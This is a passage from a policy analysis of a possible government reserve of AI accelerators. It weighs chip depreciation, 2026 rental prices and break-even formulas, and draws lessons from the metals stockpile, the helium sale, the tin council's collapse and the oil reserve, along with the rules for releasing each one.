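| H100 | March 2022 | 989 trillion | 700 watts | 1.4 trillion |
| B200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | about 2,250 trillion | 1,000 watts | about 2.3 trillion |

Nvidia's main GPU generations came 22 and 24 months apart, with improved versions such as the H200 and B300 in between. The energy used per calculation fell by about 45% from the A100 to the H100, and by a little over a third from the H100 to the B200. By September 2026 companies were already competing for the next generation, Rubin.

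New chips also deliver more performance per dollar, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated that this figure grows by about 30% a year. If the price of computing fell in proportion, an old chip's output would lose about 23% of its value each year, since $1/1.3$ is about 0.77. The chip itself would lose somewhat more, because it would also have one less year to run.

Accelerators lose value more slowly in company accounts. A firm that buys a $30,000 accelerator and assumes it will last six years records $5,000 of depreciation a year, or 17% of the price. If it assumes five years, it records $6,000 a year, or 20%. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of change in AI. Meta raised its assumption from five years to five and a half at the same time.

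Companies estimate the useful lives of their chips for their accounts, and they report higher profits when they assume longer lives. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against companies, argued in 2025 that big technology firms were overstating these lives to improve their reported results. He had a financial interest in the argument, since short sellers gain when share prices fall. He reasoned that Nvidia's product cycle lasts only two or three years. But a new model doesn't make the old one useless. Airlines, for example, fly old aircraft profitably for years after a better one comes out.

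Rental prices are better evidence than either, because customers pay them, and they rose for old chips in 2026. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, an hour on an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Computing prices had historically fallen exponentially.

H100 rents kept rising in the summer. A Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), put the rent on 7 September at $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month before. The newer H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200 for $6.75. The B200 cost about twice as much per hour as the H100 but did more than twice the arithmetic, so customers paid slightly more per calculation on the four-year-old H100. Companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips had reportedly turned to H100s.

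Measures of these rents differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53 an hour, 29% above an index of actual transactions in mid-October. An agency that valued its reserve at advertised prices would overstate what it could sell the computing for. The direction of rents is clearer than their level. At the end of November, H100 and H200 rents were still rising from week to week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

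Electricity costs will not justify retiring an H100 soon. The chip draws perhaps 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server and some cooling, which costs about 13 cents an hour at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. The rent would have to fall by about 95% from October's $2.74 an hour before it no longer covered the electricity. Operators will retire the chip sooner at a site with no spare power capacity, because a B200 does 60% more work per watt.

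How much of this will last depends on why chips were scarce in 2026. CNAS traces the shortage to chipmakers that invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024, just as demand from AI companies took off. A new factory takes two to four years to build. The head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, expected supply to catch up in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Meta responded by planning to keep some older data centres running longer than it had intended.

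The same industry has repeatedly built too much capacity. After the pandemic shortage, chipmakers expanded to meet duplicate orders from customers, then lost heavily when those orders vanished. Repeated gluts have cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Rents in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that accelerators hold their value in ordinary years, and a planner who assumed they do would risk buying at the top of the market.

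Customers who could not get new chips in 2026 readily took old ones. A blockade of Taiwan would cause a much more severe shortage, so a reserve of four-year-old accelerators would probably be heavily used, even if their price had fallen a long way before the blockade began.

### What a stored chip lacks

To be usable, a boxed accelerator needs a powered building, a server with ordinary processors and memory, and switches and cables to connect it to other accelerators. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so running 10,000 stockpiled H100s would take 1,250 servers and up to nearly 13 megawatts, before any cooling. Newer chips are harder to house, since Blackwell's densest racks draw around 120 kilowatts each.

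A government could save money by storing only accelerators, but it would then have to buy the other hardware during an emergency, when prices could be much higher. CNAS found that the prices of some types of DRAM, the working memory in every server, rose by more than 600% in 2025. Prices of the flash memory in storage drives rose by more than 300%. A planner who had stored accelerators in 2024 and left the memory for later would have faced these increases even without a war or blockade.

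Storing complete servers with their switches would be safer, but it would tie up more money in ageing equipment and commit the reserve to a particular kind of building.

The component in short supply also changes quickly. In 2024 and 2025 power was the most common constraint on AI companies, but by 2026 most were shorter of chips than of power. Sam Altman noted the change and said the bottleneck "goes back and forth". Congress takes more than a year to approve a stockpile purchase, so a reserve of only one component could easily arrive after the shortage had moved to another.

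### The break-even chance of a cut-off

Storing metal is cheap. In fiscal 1990, the stockpile's operating funds were $31 million, about 0.3% of the $9.6 billion its materials were worth. The materials also held their dollar prices fairly well. Of the surplus items that the Inspector General examined, 13 had lost a total of $16 million in market value since they became surplus and six had gained a total of $10 million. The net loss was $6 million on a surplus of $1.5 billion, although inflation had greatly reduced what those dollars could buy.

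The larger cost is interest on the money tied up in the stock, which does not appear in the stockpile's budget. At 5%, interest on the 1990 stock would have been $480 million a year, about fifteen times the operating funds. A stock of accelerators worth the same amount and losing 30% of its value a year would cost a further $2.9 billion in the first year.

Whether such costs are worthwhile depends on how likely an emergency is. Suppose the government spends $1 on a good and keeps it for a year. Interest costs $r$ and storage costs $s$. If nothing happens, the good is worth $1 - d$ at the end of the year, where $d$ is the yearly loss of value (and no longer the cost of interrupting work, as in the earlier inequality). If supply fails, the good is worth $v$. In the meantime it may earn an income $y$ from ordinary work. With a chance $p$ of a cut-off during the year, the government breaks even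 when

$$p\,v + (1-p)(1-d) + y = 1 + r + s$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even chance:

$$p = \frac{r + s + d - y}{v - 1 + d}$$

If the true chance is higher than this, holding the good is worth the cost. The table gives illustrative values, not forecasts, assuming that interest and storage together cost 5% and that the good is worth three times its purchase price in an emergency.

| What the government holds | Loss of value $d$ | Income $y$ | Break-even chance per year |
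|---|---|---|---|
| Metal that keeps its price | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Idle chip, six-year life | 17% | 0 | 10% |
| Idle chip losing 30% a year | 30% | 0 | 15% |
| Idle chip, two-year life | 50% | 0 | 22% |
| Chip doing some paid work | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| Fully employed chip | 30% | 30% | 2% |

A chance of 2.5% a year corresponds to one cut-off in 40 years, and 15% to one in about seven. A planner who expected a cut-off every 20 years would buy the metal but not the idle chip. To justify buying it at that frequency, an idle chip losing 30% a year would have to be worth 7.7 times its purchase price in the emergency. A few thousand accelerators used to find the flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker did could be worth far more than that. But idle chips make sense only for tasks of such exceptional value, and a general stock for hospitals, banks and everyone else would be hard to justify.

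The formula favors chips by valuing them at three times their original price whenever the emergency comes. If a chip's price had fallen 30% by then, and the chip were worth three times that lower price, $v$ would be 2.1 and the break-even chance would be 25%. The formula's assumption is reasonable for a reserve that replaces its chips every year, but much less so for one that Congress funds once and does not renew.

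The purchase price also matters because $v$ is measured against it. If a shortage doubles the chip's price while its value in an emergency stays the same, $v$ falls from 3 to 1.5, and the break-even chance for the idle chip rises to 44%. The best time to stock a reserve is during a glut, but few people in Washington are likely to be worried about chips then.

### Why a busy machine is not spare

Paid work makes the biggest difference in the table, lowering the break-even chance for a chip from 15% to about 2%, slightly below the figure for metal. An income of 30% a year is plausible in the 2026 market. At October's transaction price, an H100 rented out every hour of the year would bring in about $24,000, close to the lowest price paid for one in 2023. The owner would have to pay for the server, building, electricity and staff out of that, and some hours would go unsold.

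But the cost of interrupting paid work has to be subtracted from the chip's value to the reserve. The fully employed chip is worth 3 in an emergency. If interrupting its users costs 1, the net value is 2 and the break-even chance rises from 2% to about 4%. If the interruption costs 2, the net value is 1 and the break-even chance is 17%, higher than for an idle chip. So when the ordinary work is worth two-thirds as much as the emergency work, paid employment no longer helps the case for a reserve.

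Interruptions probably do users more harm in an emergency, because they can't just rent another machine when everyone is short of them. Interrupting work that can wait does less harm, but that work also brings in less money. A reserve manager therefore has to trade off income against availability, and the middle of the table, at around 9%, may be a more realistic target than 2%. Officials might also be unwilling to take machines from paying users.

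The National Defense Stockpile faced a small version of this choice when it lent metals to government agencies and contractors. In November 1977 it had about $5.7 million of materials on loan, including 41% of its iridium, although its whole iridium stock was too small for even the highest-priority needs. Most borrowers used the metal without altering it, and the agreements required them to return it on demand. But officials had extended some loans several times, and some borrowers had partly used up the metal or mixed it into alloys and would have had to replace it. Staats warned of unexpected shortages if the metal came back late. A delay might have been tolerable in the three-year war planners had in mind, but a data centre that took a week to clear its machines would be no use in a five-day cyberattack.

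## How government buying and selling affects markets and private stocks

The break-even calculation took the price of a chip as given, but a government can push the price up by building a reserve quickly or down by selling one quickly. Private firms may also keep smaller stocks of their own if they expect the government to supply them in a shortage, which economists call crowding out.

### Buying in a shortage

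Suppose the government buys an amount equal to a share $g$ of what a market normally trades in a year. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and $\eta$ the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases. The price then rises by roughly

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx \frac{g}{\varepsilon + \eta}$$

Mines can't expand quickly, so in the first year the supply elasticity $\varepsilon$ might be 0.1 and the demand elasticity $\eta$ 0.2. A government purchase that adds 10% to demand then raises the price by about a third, and other users give up two-thirds of the metal the government gets. After several years the elasticities might be 1 and 0.5. The same purchase then raises the price by only about 7%, and new production supplies two-thirds of the metal.

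Tin in the Korean War was close to the first case. The United States mined almost none, and Congress had suddenly given the stockpile $2.9 billion to spend on tin and other materials. The New York price of tin rose from less than 80 cents a pound in June 1950 to more than $1.80 by February 1951. In March the government stopped buying tin for the stockpile and made the Reconstruction Finance Corporation the country's only importer. By August the price had fallen close to a dollar.

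The timing suggests that official buying mattered a great deal, but it can't have been the only cause, because manufacturers and other governments were also hoarding and the fear of a world war eased during 1951. Prices of copper, lead and zinc are less informative because the government froze most American prices in January 1951. Factories then faced shortages of those metals instead of higher prices.

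Early stockpile managers knew that their plans could move prices. Keys found that a 1948 report to Congress called for secrecy because sellers who knew the plans would raise prices. Today the government publishes the maximum quantity of each material that it may buy or sell, so traders know the limits but not the actual purchases. Secrecy would hardly be possible for a reserve of accelerators, since Nvidia would know about any large order for its own chips.

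### Selling a reserve

Mining companies have complained about sales as well as purchases. In 1976 the American Mining Congress told a congressional committee that the stockpile badly disrupted metal markets, and that the heads of most mining companies would be content without one. Producers have an interest in keeping surplus metal off the market, but the stockpile was large enough to worry them. In a 1989 dissertation, which Keys cites, Patricia Perkins argued that the stockpile's effect on prices had depended on its size.

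When Congress authorised the sell-off in the defence act for fiscal 1993, it also created the Market Impact Committee to advise the stockpile manager on the likely economic effects, at home and abroad, of every purchase and sale. Its members came from the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Energy, the Interior, State and the Treasury, and later also from Homeland Security. The Stock Piling Act also directs managers to avoid unduly disrupting the usual markets. These rules protect producers but slow the disposal of surpluses.

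The government's helium programme stored the gas underground near Amarillo, Texas, and by the mid-1990s it owed the Treasury about $1.4 billion. In the Helium Privatization Act of 1996, Congress set the terms of sale itself, ordering the programme to sell nearly all of the stock by 2015, at a steady pace and at a minimum price that would repay the debt.

This price did not depend on how scarce helium was. It was above the commercial price at first, but as demand from hospitals, chip factories and laboratories grew, it became a benchmark for private contracts. In 2000 the National Research Council predicted that the sale would have little effect on helium users, but in 2010 it concluded that the sale had harmed some of them and that the pricing rule could make helium cheap enough to encourage waste. A low price also gave companies less reason to develop new sources.

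By then the reserve supplied roughly a third of the world's helium. The programme was due to lose its funding in 2013, once it had repaid its debt, which would have cut off that supply while gas was still in the ground. Congress passed the Helium Stewardship Act that September to keep the reserve open and begin auctions. In the last auction, in 2018, the industrial gas company Air Products bought everything on offer, at more than twice the previous year's average price. The government sold the remaining gas and the storage site to another gas company, Messer, in June 2024.

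Accelerators held for sale on such a schedule would lose value much faster than helium did. Congress could avoid the worst losses by letting managers sell at market prices whenever a better chip was available. A reserve that replaced its 240,000 accelerators every four years would sell 60,000 a year. That is probably too few to disturb the market in a year like 2026, but perhaps enough to upset cloud companies during a glut.

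### The tin council's collapse

A buffer stock is meant to move prices, so it can fail in a way that a defence stock can't. From 1956 the International Tin Council, an organisation of producing and consuming countries, tried to keep the price of tin within an agreed range. The manager of its buffer stock bought tin when the price neared the bottom of the range and sold when it neared the top. The council also limited members' exports when prices were weak.

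In the early 1980s the International Tin Council's agreed price range was too high. Brazil, which was not a member, greatly increased its output, and drinks companies switched from tinplate cans to aluminium. The council's buffer stock manager kept buying tin to hold the price up, and borrowed from banks against the tin he already held, whose value depended on the price he was supporting. On 24 October 1985 he told the London Metal Exchange that he had run out of money.

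The exchange stopped trading tin and did not resume until 1989. The price more than halved within about six months of the halt. The council owed about £900 million to banks and metal brokers, who sued its member governments. Britain's House of Lords ruled that the governments were not liable, and the creditors settled in 1990 for £182.5 million.

The United States did not join the last international tin agreement, but it owned more tin than the International Tin Council did. After South-East Asian producers objected to its stockpile sales, it agreed in 1983 to limit them to 3,000 tonnes a year. When the council collapsed in 1985, the United States had no similar debts because it had not borrowed against its tin or guaranteed anyone a price.

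A compute reserve that tried to hold down rents or guarantee chipmakers a minimum price would take the same risk as the council. Rents are harder to steady than metal prices because a manager can't buy compute hours when rents are low and store them to sell when rents are high.

### Why private holders may keep less

A trader who stores metal for a possible shortage gains only if the price rises enough to cover the years when nothing happens. If the chance of a cut-off is $q$ a year, a tonne normally costs $P_0$, and interest and storage cost $k$, traders add to their stocks until the price they expect in a cut-off, $P_s$, satisfies

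$$q\,(P_s - P_0) = k$$

A hypothetical metal costs $100 a tonne, with $k$ at $10 and $q$ at 10%. Traders will keep buying until they expect a price of $200 in a cut-off. If the cut-off price would be $300 with no stocks, and each 1,000 tonnes stored lowers it by $10, traders will hold 10,000 tonnes in total. The table shows what happens when the government also stores the metal, and when traders expect officials to cap the price at $180 in an emergency.

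| Government stock (tonnes) | Private stock (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Price in a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | $200 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | $200 |
| 15,000 | None | 15,000 | $150 |
| None, price cap expected | None | None | $180, with severe shortages |
| 6,000, price cap expected | None | 6,000 | $180, with milder shortages |

In the second row, the government spends $600,000 without making the country any safer. In the third, it buys 15,000 tonnes, but total stocks rise by only 5,000. Under the price cap, a 10% chance of gaining $80 is worth $8 a year to traders, which doesn't cover the $10 cost of storage. They therefore hold nothing, and every tonne the government stores adds to the total.

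Wright and Williams (1982) argue in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions* that public oil storage is justified only if something distorts the private market, such as a price ceiling that the government can't rule out imposing in future. In that case, public storage can undo much of the harm. How much the government should store also depends on other policies, such as tariffs.

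The example also assumes that traders compete, judge the risks correctly, can borrow and store as cheaply as the government, and trust it to release its stock if supply is cut off. The condition about price ceilings often fails. The United States froze prices in January 1951 and controlled oil prices for most of the 1970s. Firms may also store too little because they ignore the harm that a shortage does to everyone else. Newkirk makes this argument for a microelectronics reserve.

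Companies may also doubt that the government will release its stocks when they are needed. According to *Testing substitution between private and public storage in the U.S. oil market* (Scheitrum, Carter and Jaffe, 2017), presidents have often used the Strategic Petroleum Reserve too little or too late to prevent economic damage. A refiner that has noticed this will keep its own oil. The National Defense Stockpile probably crowds out few private stocks too, because manufacturers can't expect metal from it in an ordinary commercial shortage. Project Vault is more likely to crowd them out, because its customers are the companies that would otherwise hold the minerals.

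Officials have sometimes hoped that government stockpiles would encourage private ones rather than crowd them out. A 2021 order by President Biden described the stockpile as a model for companies building up their own inventories. But Keys points out that companies tend to return to lean inventories once supply is steady.

There are few private stocks of compute to crowd out, since nobody can store compute hours and companies rarely leave accelerators idle. Some customers pay for a backup, such as a contract with a second cloud company. A hospital might cancel such a contract if it expected a government data centre to take over in a cyberattack. A rule that let the government claim 5% of commercial accelerators in a crisis could also act as a price cap. If the government paid less than the market rate, operators would have less reason to keep spare machines. Paying the full rate would avoid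 this, but it would cost more in the years when the government was spending heavily on other things.

### Hoarding

Private stocks can make a shortage worse if firms build them at the wrong moment. *Oil inventory behavior*, a book on public and private oil stocks, finds that companies bought more oil because they expected prices to keep rising, which helped drive up crude prices in two of the three supply disruptions that preceded the book. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* reaches a similar result with a model of the world oil market. But in its simulations, companies do not simply absorb the oil that the government releases, and the lower price slightly reduces hoarding. This is some evidence that a public reserve can calm a market even if firms respond to it.

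Something similar happened with chips. Carmakers cut their orders in the spring of 2020, and makers of home electronics took the capacity. According to *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, a chapter of the Hoover Institution's report on chips and Taiwan, Huawei and other Chinese electronics firms then worsened the shortage by stockpiling chips before further American sanctions could cut them off. When carmakers tried to order again late in 2020, chipmakers had already promised their output to others. The average wait for an order rose from 12 weeks to 17 by the spring of 2021, and the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion of sales that year.

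Ford attributes the shortage mainly to poor planning and the pandemic's surge in demand, so Huawei's part was probably secondary. Still, Huawei bought early because it feared a cut-off, as supporters of a compute reserve recommend, and other buyers had to wait longer as a result. If Washington announced a large purchase of accelerators while supply was short, cloud companies might well place their own orders earlier.

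Ford's proposed "smart" buffer is meant to avoid such a rush. A private operator would buy and sell common chips every day from a government-owned inventory worth a few hundred million dollars. In a severe crisis, the chips would go to defence and critical infrastructure. The operator would have no price to defend, so it couldn't be ruined the way the tin council was. Ford thinks stockpiling suits memory better than processors, because rival companies make memory to common standards and the best processors would soon be outdated in storage. $300 million would buy only 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each.

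### Who would lose chips in 2026

By May 2026, CNAS had concluded that chip production was becoming the main limit on the growth of AI computing. TSMC's production lines for the most advanced AI chips were running near or above their planned capacity, partly because the company was postponing maintenance. It had also sold all the capacity of a newer manufacturing process through 2028. TSMC had reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips.

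The formula's $\varepsilon$ was close to zero, so nearly every chip that a government bought would otherwise have gone to another customer. CNAS calls the allocation of chips "zero-sum". For example, when uncertainty over export rules held up H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the production capacity to its newer Rubin chips, which American companies had ordered.

The effect on price might still be modest. Analysts expected Google to make about three million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia sells more than that. The largest shortfall in the hypothetical blockade, 235,000 accelerators, is less than 8% of Google's expected output. If the shortfall equaled 2% of world output, and buyers cut their orders by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, the price would rise by about 4%.

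The losses would fall unevenly, however. Large AI companies have long contracts and could outbid most rivals, so small cloud companies, start-ups and universities would probably be the first to run short. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource in fiscal 2026, while the largest technology companies planned to spend about $690 billion. Makers of phones and computers would also lose, because they need memory from the same factories. Analysts already expected the memory shortage to shrink the phone market by 13% and the personal computer market by 11% in 2026.

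The effect on the market would depend as much on how the government used the chips as on how many it bought. Chips kept in storage would do no computing for anyone. Chips running in a government data centre could replace some of the computing that agencies now rent, which would free commercial machines for other customers. Releasing stockpiled tin gives factories more tin, but opening a busy data centre to new users in an emergency would add no computing to the market, because its existing users would have to look for machines elsewhere.

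### The dispute over Mythos

The government may already have competed with companies for computing power without buying any chips. On 29 April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. About 50 organisations already had access. According to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites the Journal, officials were worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use.

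An administration official told Bloomberg of the same objections, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Journal also reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the President, was among those who believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The evidence that officials were worried is therefore fairly strong, though the accounts rely on unnamed people.

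It is less certain whether compute was short. An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company had a commercial reason to say so, but five weeks later it offered access to about 150 more organisations, twice the number in the disputed plan. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the offer followed several weeks of work with the government and others. Anthropic may have found more capacity in the meantime, or security may have been the main obstacle all along.

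The companies that had to wait wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and the first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws with it. If officials did hold back access to protect the government's share of computing power, they delayed work that also made the country safer.

### Whether steady purchases would add supply

Supporters of a reserve can reply that a government need not take chips from anyone if it promises to buy for long enough. Chipmakers have been slow to build factories partly because they fear that demand will vanish. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether demand for AI will last. TSMC also keeps capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. A government with a firm five- or ten-year contract could be such a customer, and Newkirk's plan for simple chips depends on a similar promise.

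The helium program gives this argument some support. In 1961 the government signed long-term contracts to buy helium from four companies, which built five plants to extract gas that would otherwise have escaped into the air. Much of the helium in the Texas reserve came from those plants. But the government ended the contracts in the early 1970s, after buying far more than it needed, and the companies sued. Chipmakers would have reason to ask whether Congress would keep a ten-year promise, since it approves most spending one year at a time.

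Government purchases would also be small compared with the cost of new factories. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona, where one factory is working and five more are to follow, or very roughly $27 billion each. If the government promised to buy $2 billion of accelerators a year for five years, about $3 billion of the $10 billion would reach TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers, because Nvidia keeps around 70% of its revenue after paying them. That is about a tenth of the cost of one factory, which would take years to produce anything. Until then, the government's chips would still come out of other customers' orders.

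The promise would also do little while TSMC has more orders than it can fill. One of the planned Arizona factories was fully booked before construction began. Chipmakers lack a buyer for the years when private orders fall, so the government could get more new capacity for its money by paying a chipmaker directly for the right to buy in those years. Chips would be cheaper then, and the government would displace fewer customers. But it would be promising to buy when nobody else wanted to, as the tin council did, so the contract would need a fixed quantity and Congress would need to set the money aside in advance.

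## Who may open a reserve, and for what

A law has to settle who may open a reserve and on what grounds. The law for the National Defense Stockpile is strict, and officials have seldom opened it. The law for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve is looser, and by the end of November 2026 that reserve held less oil than at any time since 1982. A compute reserve would need a different kind of rule, because its machines would already be in use and opening it would mean taking them away from someone.

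### The law on the metals stock

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President may release stockpiled materials whenever he or she finds that national defence requires it. During a declared war or a national emergency, any official whom the President has designated may do the same. Since 2013 the President has also been able to authorise the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition to release materials without a war or an emergency, but only for "use, manufacture, or production" for national defence. Whoever orders a release must promptly report it in writing to the armed services committees of both houses of Congress.

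No President used the 2013 provision until October 2021, when Biden designated the under secretary. His order requires the under secretary to consult the heads of the relevant departments before each release.

Congress first enacted the bar on economic or budgetary use in December 1987, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act*. The National Research Council's history suggests instead that the bar began with the defence act for fiscal 1993.

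"National defence" covers more than the armed forces. According to Keys, materials may go to manufacturers in the defence industry and in other critical sectors, including energy, hospitals and water. The restriction is on the reason for a release, so a President could release cobalt to a maker of power-station turbines because the country needs electricity to fight, but not because cobalt has become expensive. One release can serve both purposes, and Keys notes that some analysts think this has happened.

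Releasing goods from a stockpile and deciding who gets them are separate decisions. Under a 1965 order, the head of the Office of Emergency Planning would release large quantities of material after an enemy attack, and the department in charge of each resource would then have to issue its own directives to allocate it. The Stock Piling Act still leaves the details of allocation to other laws and agency rules. That gap does little harm for a material like ferrochromium, but opening a compute reserve is mostly a matter of deciding who gets to use it.

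### Ten releases in 63 years

The National Research Council counted only ten occasions in 63 years on which the government released materials from the stockpile. They appear to be these:

| Date | Material | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Six materials | War production |
| 1951–53 | As many as eight materials, worth about $60 million | Korean War |
| 1952 and 1956 | Mercury | Nuclear weapons programme |
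| 1964 | Antimony, lead, zinc and copper | Shortages, including hardship in industry |
| 1965 | Copper | Worldwide shortage |
| 1966 | Quinine sulphate | Malaria in Vietnam that resisted the synthetic drug |
| 1966 | Copper, twice | "Common defense" |
| 1969 | Nickel | Strikes at the two largest producers |
| 1979 | Chrysotile asbestos | One mine exhausted and the other not producing |
| 1996 | Up to 250 short tons of titanium sponge | Lighter battle tanks |

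These are episodes, and some of them included many decisions. The Korean War releases alone took 12 presidential orders.

The stockpile was rarely used partly because officials judged that no emergency was yet big enough, and such judgements can be wrong. Even during the Korean War, they released only about 1.5% of the stock's value and saved the rest for a larger war. Supporters can still argue that the stockpile was good insurance against a world war that never came.

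The stockpile's contents explain more. Most of the later releases had little to do with the war that planners had prepared for. Officials needed nickel because of strikes, asbestos because a mine had run out, and quinine because a newer drug had stopped working. A large, varied stock had some chance of holding the right material for such problems, and a small one has much less. By 2005 planners still had goals for only three materials, worth $90 million. Two years later the Pentagon urgently needed armour steel for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq, and the council doubted that the stockpile could have helped. Defense Secretary Robert Gates instead approved the highest priority rating for the vehicles, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Time magazine quotes the council as calling the stockpile "ineffective in responding to modern needs and threats".

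The ban on economic use can't be the main reason, because nine of the ten episodes took place before it existed. The ban would have prevented the 1964 release of copper to struggling manufacturers. The 1965 release is harder to classify, since officials invoked the common defence but the copper also steadied the market. Congress itself ordered the only release after 1987, which supplied titanium for a tank upgrade rather than for an emergency.

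The ban does matter in a peacetime shortage like the one that idled Ford's Chicago plant in 2025. The US government left the ban in place and started a second reserve. EXIM's *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?* promises manufacturers access to materials during "periods of market disruption", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any shortage. According to CSIS's *Project Vault*, the new reserve will include all 60 minerals on the government's 2025 critical list.

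### The oil reserve

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in December 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, to replace imports if foreign suppliers cut them off again. The government stores the crude in salt caverns at four sites in Texas and Louisiana. Xinhua's *U.S. strategic oil reserve falls below 300 mln barrel to 43-year low* (2026) reports that the reserve held more than 726 million barrels, nearly its full capacity, from December 2009 to July 2011.

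Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the President may sell the oil after finding a severe interruption in supply, or to meet the country's obligations to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of oil-importing countries. To find a severe interruption, the President must determine that an emergency has reduced supply and raised prices enough to threaten the national economy. High prices are therefore part of the legal case for releasing oil, but they can't justify a release of metal on their own. The Energy Department can also make exchanges, in which a company takes oil now and returns a larger amount later.

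Formal emergency sales have been uncommon. ABC News' *US oil reserve hits 44-year-low amid Iran war, global energy shortage* (2026) counts four before 2026, and the early ones were small. The government sold about 17 million barrels during the 1991 Gulf War and about 11 million after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). But the Department of Energy has made more than a dozen exchanges since 1996, often after a storm or a blocked shipping channel. In October 2026 it approved one for a hurricane in the Gulf and, two weeks later, another to support fuel supply in Louisiana. Neither event would have justified opening the metals stock unless the armed forces had been short of something.

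In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised oil prices, President Biden authorised the sale of 180 million barrels over six months, or about a million a day. That July the Treasury estimated that this release and those of allied countries had lowered the American petrol price by between 17 and 42 cents a gallon. The Treasury was judging its own administration's policy, so an independent check is useful. A million barrels a day was about 1% of world consumption. If the supply and demand elasticities add up to 0.1, the earlier price formula gives a fall of about 10%, which is $10 a barrel, or 24 cents a gallon, with oil at $100 a barrel. If they add up to 0.3, the fall is 8 cents a gallon. The Treasury's range is plausible, but its upper end requires a very unresponsive market or a large effect from the allies' oil.

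Prices were also a major reason for the 2026 release. War with Iran broke out in late February and caused the largest disruption to world oil supply on record. The IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, and President Trump authorised 172 million of them from the American reserve. Patteson and Merino reported in *Daily on Energy* (2026) that the release was also key to the administration's strategy for keeping petrol prices down before the midterm elections.

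The reserve was far from full when the release began. Xinhua's figures imply that it held about 415 million barrels in late March, or 58% of its 714 million capacity. By late August it held 289.7 million, the lowest since December 1982, when the government was still filling it for the first time. BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026) put it at 282.2 million at the end of October. It then fell faster, reaching 270.5 million in the week ending 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *US commercial crude stocks rise 3.3 million barrels in week* (2026). On 2 December Egan (2026), in *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*, asked whether the country could respond to another energy shock. In 2017 Scheitrum and colleagues worried that presidents used the reserve too little or too late, but since 2022 the worry has been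 that they use too much.

The release also took much longer than planned. The government meant to deliver the 172 million barrels within about 120 days of March, but it did not award the last contracts until 29 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). Those contracts included oil from earlier rounds, so perhaps companies had not taken all the oil offered earlier.

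Because the release was an exchange, companies must return more than 216 million barrels to the government, starting early in 2027, at no cost to the budget. That is about five barrels for every four they borrowed. Even so, a reserve that fell to 243 million barrels would recover only to about 459 million, or 64% of capacity. In 2025 Congress provided $171 million for refilling, enough to buy fewer than three million barrels at $60 each. The broad rule has made the oil reserve more useful in ordinary shortages than the metals stock, but each release leaves less oil for the next one.

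### A cyberattack, step by step

No American law yet governs the release of a compute reserve, so the following case is invented. The government data centre described earlier has 10,000 accelerators, of which 6,000 do work that can't stop and 4,000 run research. One morning attackers take down a large cloud company, and engineers find the attackers' software inside the control systems of several electricity companies.

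If Congress copied the metals law, the President could open a compute reserve at once by finding that national defence needs the release, even without knowing who the attackers were. The under secretary could also open it, but only after consulting other departments and only to help defence production, which might leave out hospitals. Other officials could open it only in a national emergency, which the law defines as a general declaration of emergency "with respect to the national defense". President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and his successors kept renewing it. If that declaration counted, these officials could have opened a compute reserve on any day of the following decade.

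A closer model is a 2021 law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" after consulting the National Cyber Director. The declaration opens a fund to help victims of a cyberattack, including civilian victims. The Secretary does not have to show that the country is at war or that national defence is at stake.

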